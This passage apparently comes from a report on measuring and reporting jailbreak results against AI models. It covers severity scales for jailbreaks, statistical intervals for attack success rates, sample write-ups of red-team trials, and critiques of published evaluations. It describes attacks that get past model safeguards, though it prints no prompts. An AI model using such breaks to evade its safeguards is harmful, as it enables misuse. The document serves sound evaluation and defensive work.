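The order also had large downsides. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse it because it took a useful tool away from defenders. Anthropic objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers. That is a strong objection to a general rule, because a test that every system fails can't separate dangerous systems from safe ones. The official who spoke to Axios limited the concern to models at or above Mythos's level, which partly answers the objection, but a narrow break would still be a poor reason to recall one of those models.

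CNAS proposes a standing process in which the government reproduces a reported jailbreak and its variants, then tests them on other companies' models. This would have addressed the two main uncertainties in June, which were how broadly the method worked and whether weaker models could do the same. An emergency suspension would be easier to defend if the government began such tests immediately and had said in advance which results would lift it.

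### Grading how serious a break is

A count of breaks treats a harmless curiosity and a universal jailbreak alike. After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic published a draft for cyber jailbreaks in July, with four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
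| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The grader adds the four scores and converts the total to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, the grading stops at CJS-0. A grader may raise the calculated level, for instance when no quick repair exists, but may not lower it.

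A jailbreak's capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but the same output would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

Under this scale, the dispute over Amazon's report is mostly about capability gain. The report would probably rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparisons are right, however easy the technique was to repeat, but it would rate much higher if the officials are right.

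Ease of weaponization is related to the one-attempt rate, and discoverability to the hours needed for a first break, both of which an evaluator may already have. Capability gain and breadth add information that a success count lacks. An evaluator should still report the underlying numbers, because adding scores hides differences. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four criteria, though the first may be much more dangerous. The grader's freedom to raise a level helps, but it also makes the result depend on who grades. Barton-Cooper and Gleave already complain that developers contest the severity of findings about their own models.

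CNAS suggests different criteria: universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the released content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or repeat the jailbreak). Depth separates a jailbreak that works for one question from one that keeps working through a long task, which Anthropic's draft doesn't score directly. This criterion would have suited AISI's result, since that jailbreak worked much better on single questions than on longer tasks. CNAS also suggests that government agencies assess the severity.

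Developers have started to describe jailbreaks by severity. In September, Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That doesn't rule out jailbreaks at CJS-3 or below, or a universal jailbreak, which might not be critical if it gives little capability gain. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the standard scores for software flaws. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, lists the system's criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

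### Questions to ask of an announced break

- What did the system actually produce, and who has confirmed it apart from the finder and the developer?
- Did the developer's rules forbid that output at the time, and do they still?
- Could a weaker or freely available model have produced the same thing without a jailbreak?
- On how many goals did the method work, and did anyone try it on harder ones?
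- How many people had attacked that version, for how many hours, before the break?
- How likely would the same news be if the safeguards were strong?
- Which details come only from someone with a stake in how serious the break looks?
- If the worst account is true, how much harm could follow before anyone can check it, and what would a pause cost in the meantime?

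## Writing the result down

Readers have to ask questions like these when a write-up leaves out the answers. An evaluator who has run a careful trial already knows most of the answers and can usually fit them on one page.

### What to include

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| System version, settings and test dates | Developers can change safeguards within days and keep the product's name |
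| Threat model, including goals and access | A rate for simple cyber tasks may not apply to complex ones |
| Success criterion | Four ways of judging one experiment gave rates from 42% to 100% |
| Who attacked, and how the evaluator recruited them | Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of FAR.AI's random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of its expert's |
| Attempts and hours for each attacker | One person may account for most of the successes |
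| Stopping rule | The same people and system can give 9% or 46%, depending on when people stop |
| Raw counts | Readers can't calculate an interval from a percentage alone |
| Judge checks | When real successes are rare, false positives can outnumber them |
| Interval and method, one-sided or two-sided | Ten straight failures give an upper limit of 26% or 31%, depending on the choice |
| Excluded and unpublished trials | Anthropic's first classifier bounty produced no universal jailbreak, or one, depending on a single excluded report |
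| Changes after testing | The developer may have fixed the weakness or introduced a new one |

When there are only a few attackers, the simplest way to report their attempts, hours and successes is a table with one row per attacker, each identified by a letter.

### Two write-ups of the eight-attacker exercise

A misleading report of the invented exercise needs only one sentence:

> The system had an attack success rate of 7.5%.

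Many readers will take 7.5% to be an attacker's chance of success, and the sentence omits that one person produced five of the six successes.

A sound version needs some details that the exercise left open, so the ones below are invented too:

> On 3 and 4 November 2026, eight volunteers from a security club attacked version 2.1 of the system at its default settings, pursuing one goal the evaluator had chosen beforehand. Each volunteer made ten attempts over two hours, and nobody stopped early. Two people read all 80 responses and agreed on every verdict, and the evaluator excluded no attempts. Six of the 80 attempts succeeded (7.5%), five by one volunteer and one by another. The 95% interval for that rate is about 2% to 28% (Wilson, using 18 effective attempts because one person's attempts resemble each other). Two of the eight volunteers (25%) succeeded at least once in ten attempts, with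 a 95% interval of 3% to 65% (Clopper–Pearson). Both intervals apply to attackers similar to these volunteers, and experts may do much better. The trial did not test other goals. The developer changed a filter on 9 November, and nobody has repeated the trial since.

If there is room for only one sentence, the attacker-level result is the better one to report: "Two of eight volunteers succeeded within ten attempts each, so the share among similar people could plausibly be from 3% to 65%."

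### Two write-ups of a test with no successes

Suppose five specialists each make 12 attempts over eight hours, and all 60 attempts fail. The tempting summary is:

> Experts spent 40 hours attacking the system and could not break it.

This is true, but it sounds more reassuring than it should. If such experts broke the system once every 20 hours on average, they would still have about a 14% chance of finding nothing in 40 hours. A better version is:

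> From 16 to 20 November 2026, five paid specialists tried to get version 2.2 to complete one forbidden task. Each made 12 attempts over eight hours, as planned, and none succeeded. Two people read all 60 responses, and the evaluator excluded no attempts. The result is compatible with up to 45% of similar specialists succeeding within 12 attempts (one-sided 95% bound). If successes occur at a constant rate, it is also compatible with up to one success per 13 hours of similar work. The trial did not cover longer searches, other goals or attacks that became public after 20 November. The developer has not changed the system since.

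### Keeping sampling error apart from other doubts

An interval accounts for the luck of the draw. Chouldechova and colleagues call this a question of reliability and distinguish it from validity, which concerns bias and systematic mismeasurement. An evaluator can show the two separately by starting with the sampling bound and adding one doubt at a time. For the 60 failed attempts:

| What the bound allows for | Upper bound on the one-attempt rate |
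|---|---|
| Chance alone, with 60 independent attempts | 4.9% |
| Also a correlation of 0.1 between one person's attempts | 10% |
| Also a judge who misses a quarter of real successes | 13% |
| Also attackers twice as likely to succeed per attempt | 27% |

The correlation has to come from other trials, because 60 failures don't show how much the attackers differ. The miss rate and the doubling are assumptions too, so 27% is not a 95% bound in the same sense as 4.9%. Publishing only the 27% would hide how much of it comes from each assumption. With the table, a reader who trusts the judge can skip the miss-rate adjustment. The table also shows that more attempts by the same five people would lower the 4.9% but not resolve the doubts about the judge or other attackers.

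The write-up should also state which population the interval describes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a system's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger set of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. In the eight-attacker exercise, the standard error was 2.3 percentage points for those eight people and 6.2 for the pool they came from, so reporting "standard error 2.3 points" is misleading unless the reader knows that it applies only to those eight.

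### Ways to show uncertainty, and how people misread them

**Intervals** are compact, and readers can compare them across reports. But even trained readers misunderstand them. In *Robust Misinterpretation of Confidence Intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) gave 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology six false statements about a confidence interval, and both groups endorsed more than three on average. A plain-language statement such as "rates from 3% to 65% are compatible with this result" at least avoids claiming a 95% probability that the true rate is in the range.

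**A full posterior distribution** lets the evaluator say how likely the attack success rate is to exceed a given level, which is what a decision-maker is likely to ask. With a uniform prior, the eight-attacker exercise gives a 95% probability that more than a tenth of similar attackers would get through within ten attempts, and a 9% probability that more than half would. Both probabilities depend on the prior, so readers who would choose a different one will get different numbers.

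The graph can also mislead. Ibrekk and Morgan (1987), in *Graphical Communication of Uncertain Quantities to Nontechnical People*, found that people asked for the average often chose the peak of the curve unless the graph marked the average. With no successes among five specialists and a uniform prior, the posterior for the share who would succeed peaks at 0%, but its average is 14%. Someone who looked only at the peak would conclude that such specialists never succeed. Luettgau and colleagues avoid this problem by marking each posterior's average with a dot and drawing the 95% interval as a line.

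**A curve of success against attempts or hours** suits a threat model with persistent attackers, because readers can look up the number of tries they care about. Ibrekk and Morgan found that cumulative curves, which have the same form, badly misled some people about the average when shown alone. A flat stretch at the end can also look like a limit on success when most testers have stopped. Showing how many testers were still working at each point, in a row below the curve, helps prevent that mistake.

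**Scenario bounds** are the right format for doubts that the data can't settle, such as how much more likely successes are to be made public than failures. However, in *At Home on the Range?*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) found that some people treat all values in a numerical range as equally likely while others think the middle values are more likely, and that adding a best estimate encourages the second reading. An evaluator with no basis for preferring any scenario should say so and leave out the midpoint.

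**Verbal terms with fixed meanings** are the easiest to read, but they are also the easiest to misunderstand. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10%, whereas US intelligence analysts use it for 5% to 20%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that people read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. People interpreted the terms more consistently when the numbers were printed beside them.

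When a report describes an attack rate with a verbal term, it also needs to give the probability and the number of attempts. A 1% chance per attempt is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, but at least one success becomes very likely over a few hundred independent attempts.

For most published trials, raw counts with an interval are enough, plus a few scenarios if there is doubt about the judge or the attackers. A posterior is more useful inside an organization whose staff have agreed on the prior.

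### When to give no percentage

An evaluator should leave out the percentage when nobody can say what it would estimate. This happens when attackers looked for any break they could find and changed goals along the way, when nobody logged the failed attempts, or when the developer changed the system midway and nobody recorded which attempts came before the change.

A test with a single attacker is a borderline case. "Three successes in five attempts" fairly describes that person's results, but "60% attack success" may lead readers to apply the rate to other attackers. In all these cases the evaluator can still report what the attacker achieved, against which version, and after how many hours.

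### Official guidance

Official guidance covers automated benchmarks better than it covers attacks by people. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models, with a section on analysing and reporting results. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, promised voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. The statistical report that followed in February also concerns benchmarks. It mainly recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions, advice that applies equally well to red teaming.

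*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the first best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results, but two of its recommendations are still useful here. The first is to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The second is to record any changes made to a test after seeing early results, including the reasons for them and how they affected the results. In red teaming, this record would include any rewording of the judge's instructions.

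Neither of two later US documents fills the gap. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), October guidelines from NIST, NSA and CISA, includes advice on notifying the government and informing the public about incidents in which AI agents break their operators' controls. But it defines such incidents as actions that no operator or adversary told the agent to take, which excludes jailbreaks. (It also uses what appears to be CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a NIST draft released for comment in November, covers measuring uplift, meaning how much a system adds to what people could do without it. Uplift matters for judging how serious a break is, but it doesn't measure how often attackers succeed.

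### How current reports measure up

Gray Swan's tracker reports raw counts well. For a contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026, its front page lists 4,508 participants, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8% per attempt. It also gives the number of participants who achieved at least one break, 1,179 (26%), which readers could not work out from the per-attempt rate.

The tracker counts each user message as one attempt. If someone breaks a system with the tenth message of a conversation, that counts as one success in ten attempts, whereas a study that counts conversations would record one success in one. The tracker's rates therefore can't be compared directly with those from such studies.

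The tracker's front page gives no uncertainty intervals, which matters most for small differences. It lists a 1.4% chance per attempt of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse, and 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol. A trial would need about 3,500 independent attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Readers have to look for the sample sizes, judge checks and stopping rules on the benchmark and methodology pages. Gray Swan says it publishes every result, which would rule out selective publication within the tracker, but outsiders have no list of tests to check this against.

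FAR.AI's technical report covers more of the list than most reports do. Timm and colleagues give the model versions, the two-week testing period, the success thresholds, the counts with Wilson intervals, and the judge's errors by subject and model. They also disclose awkward details, such as capping answers at 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text) for some models and at 30,000 or 128,000 for others. They noticed possible truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases under the lowest cap.

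This openness lets readers find a weakness in the judge checks. Timm and colleagues checked the judge on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro is among the four models in the headline comparison. Review found no real successes in the 200 responses from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so those responses can't be used to estimate how often the judge misses successes against well-defended models. Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't affect the ranking, but their evidence on missed successes comes entirely from the other two models, which broke often.

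Missed successes also make it harder for an attack to reach the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. At the judge's overall miss rate, an attack that worked on every goal would score only about 76% on average. At its higher miss rate in biology, the same attack would score about 67%, below the threshold. These misses may partly explain why random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four headline models. They can't fully explain it, because ten of the expert's attacks passed the same threshold in biology against the older Grok 4.3. The judge probably misses far fewer successes from some attacks than from others.

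The public wording is weaker than the technical report. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI wrote that it found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol "below an estimated $14,000". A reader could easily mistake that statistical bound for a price at which jailbreaks were found. "None of our 1,500 fixed attacks was a universal jailbreak" would be clearer.

Developers vary in how much detail they report about their own testing. For its public Fable 5 bounty, Anthropic reported the attempts, hours, breaks and model tested. It later said it had found no evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but that statement is much harder to interpret without the hours of attack and the kinds of attackers involved. OpenAI reported 700,000 hours of processor time for GPT-5.6, which measures effort, but nobody can convert it into expert hours.

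### Publishing counts without the attacks

Evaluators can publish almost everything on the reporting list without releasing any prompts or harmful answers. They can release a log in which each row gives codes for the attacker and the goal, the broad category of harm, the system version, the time spent and the verdict. Readers can then recalculate the rates, allow for clustering and see when attackers stopped.

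Even success counts can help attackers. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) point out in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft from July, that evaluation results that help users choose a model can also help malicious actors. They treat this as a trade-off between informative and judicious documentation. Success rates for each technique are the riskiest to publish, because an attacker can use them to decide what to try first. FAR.AI charts how much individual techniques helped but replaces some of their names with numbers. Rates for each model also show which one is easiest to break, though they put pressure on its developer to fix it.

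FAR.AI publishes a redacted report and gives the full version on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers. It also sent the full version to leading AI companies before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards.

Everyone else has to trust that the responses met the success criterion, that the goals were really harmful, that attacks counted as different weren't near copies, and that the evaluator had good reasons for excluding any trials. When a developer runs the program, non-disclosure agreements may stop participants from correcting the account.

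An independent auditor with access to the full log can answer some of these doubts by regrading a random sample, but the sample has to be large. Suppose an evaluator reports 100 successes in 5,100 attempts, or 2%. An auditor rereads a random 50 of the 5,000 recorded failures and finds no missed successes. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of recorded failures that were actually successes is then 5.8%, or about 290 attempts, so the true success rate could still be close to 8%. Rereading 500 failures without finding a missed success would lower the upper bound on the success rate to about 2.5%. The auditor should publish the number of responses reread and the number of verdicts overturned, and can do so without revealing how the attacks worked.
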